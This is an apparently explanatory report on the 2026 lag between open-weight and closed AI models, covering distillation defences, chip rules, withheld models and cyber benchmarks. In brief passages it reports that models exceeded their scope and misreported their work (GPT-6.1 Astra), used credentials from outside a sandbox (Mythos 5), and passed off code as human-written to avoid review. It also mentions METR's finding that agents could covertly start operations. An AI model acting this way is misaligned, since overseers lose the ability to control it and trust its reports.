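
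The last two are close to the lags on private benchmarks, so a large, lasting disadvantage in computing is compatible with a steady lag of less than a year. The match may be partly luck, since the tenfold figure is rough. The higher values of k already include some of the effect of distillation, so adding its benefit to that of cheaper training would count part of it twice.

### Hidden reasoning

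By late 2026, closed laboratories were making distillation harder. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as saying that the most valuable training data is Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. The reasoning shows a student model how to reach a conclusion as well as what to conclude. On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

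That is a reduction of 90% to 99%. A follower that had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning would still get 10 billion after a 90% cut, more than DeepSeek used for R1's students, but only 1 billion after a 99% cut. The measure also leaves out final answers, which remain useful for training.

Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that the result comes from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will hold. Anthropic says it has given up trillions of tokens of paid traffic because of these defences. It puts wrongly blocked requests at less than 0.1%, but since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones, and several developers have had to change their software.

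Developers trying to catch up can also switch to distilling from a different company's models. A person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use, The Business Times reports. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can see the probability it assigns to each possible next token as well as the text it produces, so an open-weight model can be more useful for distillation than a closed model of the same ability.

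### Rented chips

The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this loophole. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical chips.

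A US rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million TPP, the rule's unit of computing power, or about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 newer chips. Leading American laboratories, by contrast, will soon have data centres with millions of chips, according to Epoch AI. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American companies.

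China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised countermeasures. The rule could affect Moonshot greatly, because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. Reuters' source said that if Moonshot lost all access to those providers, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the licence requirement applies there too.

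The rule is too recent to explain earlier delays. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says it took effect immediately, while The Business Times gives the effective date as 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, or until 17 February 2027 if the later date is correct.

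Chan, who testified to a House of Representatives committee in April, said that Chinese laboratories were short of capital as well as computing power.

### Where the nine-month estimate comes from

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says that Chinese models lag by three to six months, a range it credits to Mozilla's September report, and that chip restrictions and defences against distillation could widen the gap to "an estimated nine months". It doesn't say who made the estimate or how. Mozilla's own figure of 4.4 months describes the gap before these restrictions, so the nine months appears to be the article's own projection.

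The article also cites an Epoch AI report for a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI describes that result as a lag in cyber capabilities, where open models are further behind than on its general index.

A nine-month lag is still plausible. If an open developer is three months behind on launch day and releases a major model every six months, its lag grows from three months to nine before the next launch and averages six. If it releases only once a year, the lag grows to fifteen months and averages nine. If Moonshot's reported fears came true, the lag could therefore average nine months even if the company got just as close on launch day. Releases from other developers, or smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would shorten the average lag.

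A nine-month lag would not necessarily mean that open models had fallen further behind. In February, Lambert already thought a continuing lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. The CAISI estimate that The Decoder reported and the lags on private benchmarks were also close to nine months, but Raschka's December count was only about three. The nine-month figure should count as a forecast, and readers need to know which tests it refers to before comparing it with past lags.

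### What withholding does to open developers

When a laboratory withholds a model, developers who depend on distillation cannot train on its outputs, which lowers the minimum level that public AI capabilities can be expected to reach. Epoch AI lists this among the limits of distillation, since leading laboratories could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers.

The formula for cheaper training gives a rough estimate of how much longer a follower would wait if it couldn't distill from the newest closed model. Suppose that distillation cuts the computing the follower needs to a third, which is one reading of "several times". Without it, the follower must wait another log 3/log k years for training to become cheap enough, where k is the factor by which training gets cheaper each year. The extra wait is about four or five months if k is between 16 and 26, and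 a year if k is 3.

In the earlier example, open-weight developers learned from the laboratory's April product and matched its January model in September. If the laboratory never sells the model, they match it in January or February of the next year at the higher values of k, and in September of that year at the lowest. The public is then 12 to 20 months behind instead of eight.

This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Followers would lose only part of the saving, because older closed models remain available as teachers. But the higher values of k are partly due to distillation, so training would get cheaper more slowly without it.

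How much withholding a model slows open-weight developers depends on what the other leading laboratories do. If Anthropic withholds a model while Google sells one that is just as good, developers can distill Google's. If all the leading laboratories withhold models above the same level of capability, the best model available for distillation stops improving. Open models therefore arrive most slowly when the public has no other way to get the capability.

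The 2026 defences against distillation are a partial test of how much it helps open-weight developers catch up, because hiding a model's reasoning removes some of what they could otherwise learn from a release. According to one of Reuters' sources, Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of safeguards against distillation. Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. These accounts are anonymous, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters could be late for many reasons. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

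Moonshot's results don't yet show a slowdown. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about a month closer to the closed frontier at release than K3 was. But Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on sale only eleven days after Anthropic's October announcement, so it probably collected most of the training data before the defences were fully in place. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 will be better tests, although the chip rule will make it hard to tell which restriction caused any delay.

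American open-weight developers do not face the limits on Chinese companies, and could keep advancing the open frontier if Chinese developers slow down. Amazon's Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier in early December. But some American developers rely on Chinese models, as Thinking Machines did for Inkling, so a delay at Moonshot could also slow American open models.

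## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra: models kept from the public in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a model they could have sold. Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview would be too useful to attackers, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra did not stay within the limits of its tasks as well as it should have. Both companies later sold a successor, which makes it possible to estimate how long the public waited and to look for signs that open-weight rivals shortened the wait.

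### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after the company had reviewed its alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended). Outsiders learned of the model through an accidental leak. DataLearnerAI's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card深度解读* (2026) says that Anthropic had stored a draft blog post where anyone could open it, and that the leak became known on 26 March.

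On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a 244-page account of its tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never published such a document for a model it wasn't selling, and it announced no plans to sell this one. Instead, it gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million of free use. Members such as Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were to use the model for defensive security work.

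Anthropic said it held back Mythos Preview because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argued that selling it to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He contrasted this with GPT-2, which OpenAI held back at first out of general caution. The Decoder was more sceptical and described the "too dangerous" label as a publicity tactic that OpenAI had already used for GPT-2. Anthropic got publicity, but it also gave up months of sales of its best model.

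| Date in 2026 | Step | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use of Mythos Preview begins | Anthropic's staff |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes test results | About 50 organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 come out | Fable: any customer. Mythos: selected partners |
| August | Anthropic widens access to Mythos 5 | More security teams |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 come out | Fable: any customer. Mythos: approved users |
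| 9 November | Anthropic publishes its safety report on Mythos 5.2, released with Fable 5.2 | The same, plus business customers through a security product |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud for the US government | Verified public-sector security teams |

Fable 5 launched 105 days after internal use began. This slightly understates the release delay, because the model existed before staff could use it. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February, which would make the delay 114 days.

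Both counts treat Fable 5 as the public form of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June release describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model, the most capable the company had trained. So the public never received Mythos Preview itself, but got a model at least as good for most purposes. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April, which may have given customers similar general ability before June, so the public's wait for that level of ability may have been shorter than Anthropic's 105-day delay.

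### One model with two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable adds a set of classifiers, programs that check what a customer is asking for. When a classifier detects a high-risk request, such as one about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic found that Fable scored about as well as Mythos where the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they did.

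The public frontier therefore differs by ability. In June, customers could use Anthropic's best model for ordinary software work, 105 days after its staff got Mythos Preview, but for a working attack on a known flaw they had Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) and exploit writing. By 30 November, customers had been waiting 279 days for Anthropic to sell them the cyber abilities its staff had in February.

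This count leaves out some of the ways access widened. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes an expansion in August. By November, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan did not need individual approval to use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. Businesses are fairly ordinary customers, so the ability to find flaws in one's own code had arguably become public by then, though free use of the same model for security research had not.

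Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still adding approved groups at the end of November instead of lifting the restriction. The company had also made the restriction less disruptive. Help Net Security says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic claimed that the safeguards were just as robust. If so, most of the additional requests that Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless.

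Open models probably did not lead Anthropic to release Fable 5 earlier. Anthropic says it released the model because new safeguards made a general release safe, and no open-weight model was close enough to pressure it into one. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from the same month, scored nine points below Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot did not publish the weights of Kimi K3 until seven weeks after Fable 5 launched.

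Anthropic could instead have been responding to open competition it expected. The Decoder reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks at first predicted that attackers would have comparable capabilities within six months of the Mythos announcement, and later said this was happening faster. A laboratory gains less from withholding a model if it expects a substitute soon. But Anthropic did not give this as a reason in June, and the forecast covers every way of getting such a capability, including closed products.

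After K3 came out, Anthropic changed its pricing but kept the cyber restrictions in place. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) estimates that typical work would cost 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, and presents this as a response to customers' feedback. K3 cost less than a third as much as Fable 5, which presumably influenced some of that feedback.

### GPT-6 Astra and its shelved successor

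OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited group of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT users were to get it over the following days. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI built Astra to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, so ordinary customers can't use the ability behind the 100% score. A comparison that relies on that score would overstate the capabilities available to the public.

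Astra refuses some requests, such as those for working demonstrations of an exploit, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart. OpenAI planned to give approved specialists a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's arrangement is similar, except that Fable passes such requests to an older model instead of refusing them.

Standart also says OpenAI had delayed Astra to strengthen its security. The company didn't say when it first used the finished model internally, so the length of the delay can't be calculated as it can for Mythos.

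OpenAI had expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped the plan in late September after internal tests. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the tests found problems with safety, alignment and authorisation. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

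Separate safeguards can't stop a model from overstepping its instructions as easily as they can limit misuse. A classifier can recognise a request to write an exploit, but a model can overstep while booking a flight or tidying a database, so there is no subject to block. OpenAI therefore had to improve the model or replace it.

The decision was also a little surprising, because OpenAI had promoted GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. On a new test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Either the update made this behaviour worse or testing of GPT-6.1 revealed a problem that the earlier test had missed.

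Companies sometimes release models that overstep their limits. In November, Anthropic reported tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain a model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Anthropic had been selling the public access to Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, since June, though it may not have had these results then. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so 39% overstates how often the model would do this in normal work. The two companies' tests also differ too much to show whose model behaved worse.

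OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but never did, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead. Assuming GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as GPT-6.1, the public got that level of capability 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended October date. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2% higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

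OpenAI did not mention open models when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or, in these accounts, when it launched the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro thirteen days before that launch, but companies release closed models so often that the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Bloomberg points to a more immediate rivalry with Anthropic, reporting that OpenAI compared the new model with Anthropic's Fable days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The cancellation is better evidence of how much open models influence OpenAI's release decisions, because K3 had been downloadable for two months and OpenAI still called off a launch that was weeks away.

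Prices again changed more clearly than release dates. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, down from $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 for output in July. InfoCity describes the $10 price as unchanged, so OpenAI must have cut it before releasing GPT-6.2 Sol, and perhaps before K3.1 Pro went on sale.

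In October, OpenAI also published mathematics papers that came from a model it had not released. Its gold-medal mathematics model of 2025 was a similar case. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, so such papers are good evidence of what internal frontier models can do in mathematics. They don't show how many problems the model failed to solve, what each proof cost, or how well the model does at anything else, and they don't give anyone outside the company access to it.

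### What a laboratory gains by keeping a model

A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to a laboratory if its rivals don't have it. Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of a rival, measured at their current pace, and has a model that doubles the pace of its research. If it keeps the model to itself for six months, it makes twelve months' worth of progress while its rival makes six, and its lead grows from three months to nine. If it sells the model from the first day and the rival gets the same benefit, both make twelve months' worth of progress and the lead stays at three. But a laboratory that keeps the model to itself loses six months of sales, which might have paid for more chips.

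In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's staff spent eleven weeks reviewing the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the change, and guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup.

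METR's estimate of the speedup is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. He thinks that reading no longer holds when the internal models are included.

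The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives rough dates for three of these models. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When METR published its report on 5 November, Model 2 had been finished for at least 97 days and was still unreleased. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than anything the public had seen. Fable 5.2 came out within days of the report and may be one of the three. Its delay was similar to the one before Fable 5 if it is Model 2, and shorter if it is Model 3 or 4.

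Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. Those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because staff gave them quickly in informal polls and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. If employees worked 12 times as fast but the company progressed only twice as fast, most of the gain would be lost, perhaps to waiting for chips or for experiments to finish.

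There are several reasons to doubt that AI has doubled the pace:

- METR gets a speedup of only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing Anthropic's scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
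- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than it is at research.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast.
- Much of the speedup in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI.

In June, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 as a much weaker researcher than the company's own engineers. The faults it listed included calling a software release healthy without checking properly and trying to pass off the model's code as a human's to avoid a second review. METR also heard that the models mostly assist researchers and do little research alone. An assistant can still double the pace of research, but a company whose researchers have to supervise it can't expand its research simply by running more copies.

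The two companies have acted on the incentive in different ways. Two of the classifiers in Anthropic's Fable 5 are meant to detect attempts to distil the model and work on competing frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models. In effect, Anthropic sells the model but withholds its most strategically useful ability, which is helping to build other frontier models. Anthropic wrote that it did not want to help other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The classifiers also protect its lead, and nothing the company has done so far makes it possible to tell the safety motive from the commercial one.

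OpenAI, by contrast, sells GPT-6.2 Astra, the first public model it has rated "High" for AI self-improvement, the ability to accelerate the development of new AI. The company added more monitoring and stricter filters for dangerous requests, but made the model available to ordinary subscribers. In interviews by Field and colleagues, half of the researchers with a clear view predicted that laboratories would keep such models internal. This release counts against that prediction, although OpenAI may have a still better research model internally. OpenAI has said that it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

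### How far ahead insiders are

Buck estimated the value of inside knowledge by asking how far into the future an outsider would need to see to know as much as an employee of a leading laboratory knows now. This view of the future would include only what Buck would learn by that date from published work and rumours. His median guess is 2.5 months, and he says company staff he asked gave a similar answer.

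This estimate is about information, so it doesn't translate directly into a gap in capability. The public knew a good deal about Mythos Preview from 7 April but couldn't use it. An employee knows only one company's secrets, and the best model may be at another. Buck also talks to laboratory staff all the time, so most people are further behind than he is. He thinks insiders' main advantage is knowing how companies train models to be safe and how well that works, rather than knowing what the models can do.

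He expects competition to shrink this advantage in the near term, but thinks it could grow if one company pulls clearly ahead. The longer record fits his near-term prediction. Fable 5 came out 105 days after the internal debut of Mythos Preview, about half of GPT-4's seven-month delay, although GPT-4's delay is counted from an earlier stage of training. Delays have not obviously become shorter since then, as Model 2 spent months inside Anthropic.

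The second part has not been properly tested. METR's figure is higher for Anthropic than for all developers together, which could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead or could be a quirk of the benchmarks. The two leaders' models on the market looked close in November, so neither company could assume that customers would wait for it. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on one professional benchmark at a twentieth of the cost.

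The autumn also showed that outsiders can misjudge the pace of progress even when they know the latest models. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speedup, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. They are among the best-informed people outside the laboratories, but on this question, at least, they were probably more than 2.5 months behind.

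The faster models improve, the further behind a given release delay leaves the public. Closed models gained about one point a month on Epoch's index between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, a delay of 105 days leaves the public about 3.5 points behind the laboratory. At twice that pace, the same delay leaves it 7 points behind. Open-weight developers would also need to speed up to avoid falling further behind. The laboratories also run their models with far more computing power than customers do, as Peter Wildeford argues in a passage that Zvi quotes, so they can get more out of the same model.

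### Learning about models that nobody sells

Outsiders now have several ways to learn about internal models, but they reach different people and arrive at different times.

| Route | What it reveals | To whom | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Risks from models in internal use | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Up to three months |
| EU code of practice | A developer's safety report on a model | The EU's AI Office | Around the time the model goes on sale |
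| METR's work at Anthropic | Pace of progress and existence of three unreleased models | The public, with cuts | From a few weeks to four months after training |
| Anthropic's share prospectus | Whether research has passed a speed threshold | The public | Perhaps four months |

SB 53, a California law, is the only one of the four that requires reports on models a company uses internally but doesn't sell. Buck describes it as a weak form of the transparency he would like. The reports go to a state office, so researchers and customers learn nothing from them directly. A model that a company starts using just after one report might also go unreported for three months, whereas Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview 42 days after internal use began.

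Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with European AI law. The code ties its safety reports to putting a model on the market, so they are useful for judging Fable 5 but of little use for a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI abandoned before it went on sale.

Anthropic also publishes its own risk reports, but these can leave out its best model. Its policy requires a report to cover internal models only when the company decides that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The February 2026 report covered nothing more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview. In May, METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research even for the models it covered.

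The August report shows how much outside reviewers can add. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR was allowed to read. In the public version, Anthropic called the speedup from AI large but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twofold, and it called a speedup of more than twofold "plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

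Anthropic uses the factor of two as an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later.

Five days after that, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the company's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. According to the safety report for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model probably does not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible. But someone who read only the safety report would have seen much less reason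 for concern than an investor would.

Outside reviewers need the company's permission to publish non-public evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say which conclusions they affected. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the cuts. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

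His argument has some force, since open-weight developers catch up partly by using published methods. It applies much less to the size of a speedup, the date a model finished training or its test score, because a rival can't learn from these how to build the model. METR managed to publish a good deal of such information.

McCandlish said the review was separate from Anthropic's promise in September to have outside evaluators work within the company. These embedded evaluators could learn of a new model while it is still in training, long before an occasional visitor would, but whether the public hears about it would still depend on who controls what they publish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement from the first half of the year, in which METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside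 the companies could plausibly have started a small operation of their own without anyone's knowledge. Because that finding covers several companies together, it is less informative about any single model.

Outsiders learned of some of these models by accident. The March leak revealed Mythos Preview twelve days before Anthropic announced it. Standart reports that a research model that OpenAI never meant to release was central to the July break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Without the break-in, people outside OpenAI might never have heard of that model.

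Delaney and Acharya argued in 2025 that the US government should require companies to report on their most capable internal systems, how they use them and how they protect them, rather than rely on accidents or goodwill. They also want CAISI, the government's testing body, to examine models earlier in development. Their main worry is theft, because a country that steals an internal model reaches the frontier without waiting for a release or for its own developers to catch up. They doubt that companies will pay for adequate protection themselves, since the strictest security is expensive and slows research.

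Delaney and Acharya also think defenders could use the release delay to prepare with the new model before attackers have anything similar. Project Glasswing did this about seven months later, without a law requiring it. Anthropic also briefed American agencies about Mythos Preview, including CISA, which handles cybersecurity. Under a rule like the one Delaney and Acharya propose, officials could have known about the model in February without relying on Anthropic to volunteer the information.

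## GLM-5.2 and the cyber lag: how long defenders have

In April 2026, members of Project Glasswing got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which gave them a head start on attackers. An open-weight model of the same ability would end that head start, because anyone could run it without a developer blocking dangerous requests or banning customers. A closed rival's developer can do both, so its release would not necessarily end the head start.

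The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's AI testing body, calls this head start "preparation time". It lasts from the day defenders can use a capability until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities.

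### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking into a website or defeating a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks need a technical background but little security experience, eight need an expert with ten years or more, and the other 44 are in between. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

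At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model.

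Small weaknesses matter more in a long attack. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time would complete all 32 steps in about 19% of runs, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would complete them in only 3%. This may be why the lag was longer on the simulation. But AISI gives that result less weight because it has far fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular hacking skill or is bad at carrying out a long plan.

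The American testing body CAISI reached a similar estimate a little earlier in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, but its general abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber and six months behind overall. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, so a faulty hosting company can't explain the result.

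### Fewer months, but perhaps not a smaller difference

The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders therefore had less time in 2026. It is less clear that open models had come closer to closed models in ability, because progress in closed models had also sped up.

According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. At the eight-month rate, a lag of six to ten months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models can. At the 4.7-month rate, a lag of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On these figures, the gap in task length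 did not shrink. If closed models were already improving at the faster rate in 2025, the gap shrank from a factor of 2.4 to 4.4 down to a factor of 1.8 to 2.8.

### What an attempt costs

The open models were much cheaper to run. The table gives AISI's figures, which use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
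|---|---|---|
| One network attack using 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| The same | The same | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| The same | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

Low prices can partly make up for a low success rate, because an attacker can afford more attempts. A model that completes an attack in one run out of ten has a 52% chance of completing it at least once in seven runs. But repetition doesn't help if the attack includes a step the model can never do, and in a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they show what a model can do to a weakly protected network.

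AISI thinks its estimates of the open models' abilities may be slightly too low, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. GLM-5.2 had matched closed models from February, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured. AISI declined to predict the lag, saying it could not tell from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

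### GLM-5.3 and Epoch's cyber index

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai says in its documentation, *GLM-5.3*, that the model has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from post-training. Its scores on tests of exploitation (using a flaw to attack a program) more than doubled, and Z.ai says this ability "developed faster than we expected". If post-training alone produced this gain, a developer can make a large advance in cyber capabilities without the months of pretraining that a new base model needs, and defenders may get little warning.

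Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported in October that GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cyber index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. Although AISI put GLM-5.2's lag at four to seven months, Epoch's result doesn't show that open models had fallen further behind. AISI's range spans separate lags for short tasks and for network attacks, and Epoch's single figure falls within it. Epoch also used different tests on a different model.

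Detecting a change in the lag would require the same evaluator to test both models in a similar way, and CAISI comes closest to that. It put GLM-5.2 level with a model just over four months older, and it estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. That suggests a steady lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate in the same range from the research firm Lyptus, which used 291 tasks and found open models 5.7 months behind in the spring, before either GLM model came out.

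### Did an open model reach Mythos Preview's level?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the earlier lag of four to seven months had held, an open-weight model should have matched it between 7 August and 7 November. By one measure, an open-weight model did match it well before December.

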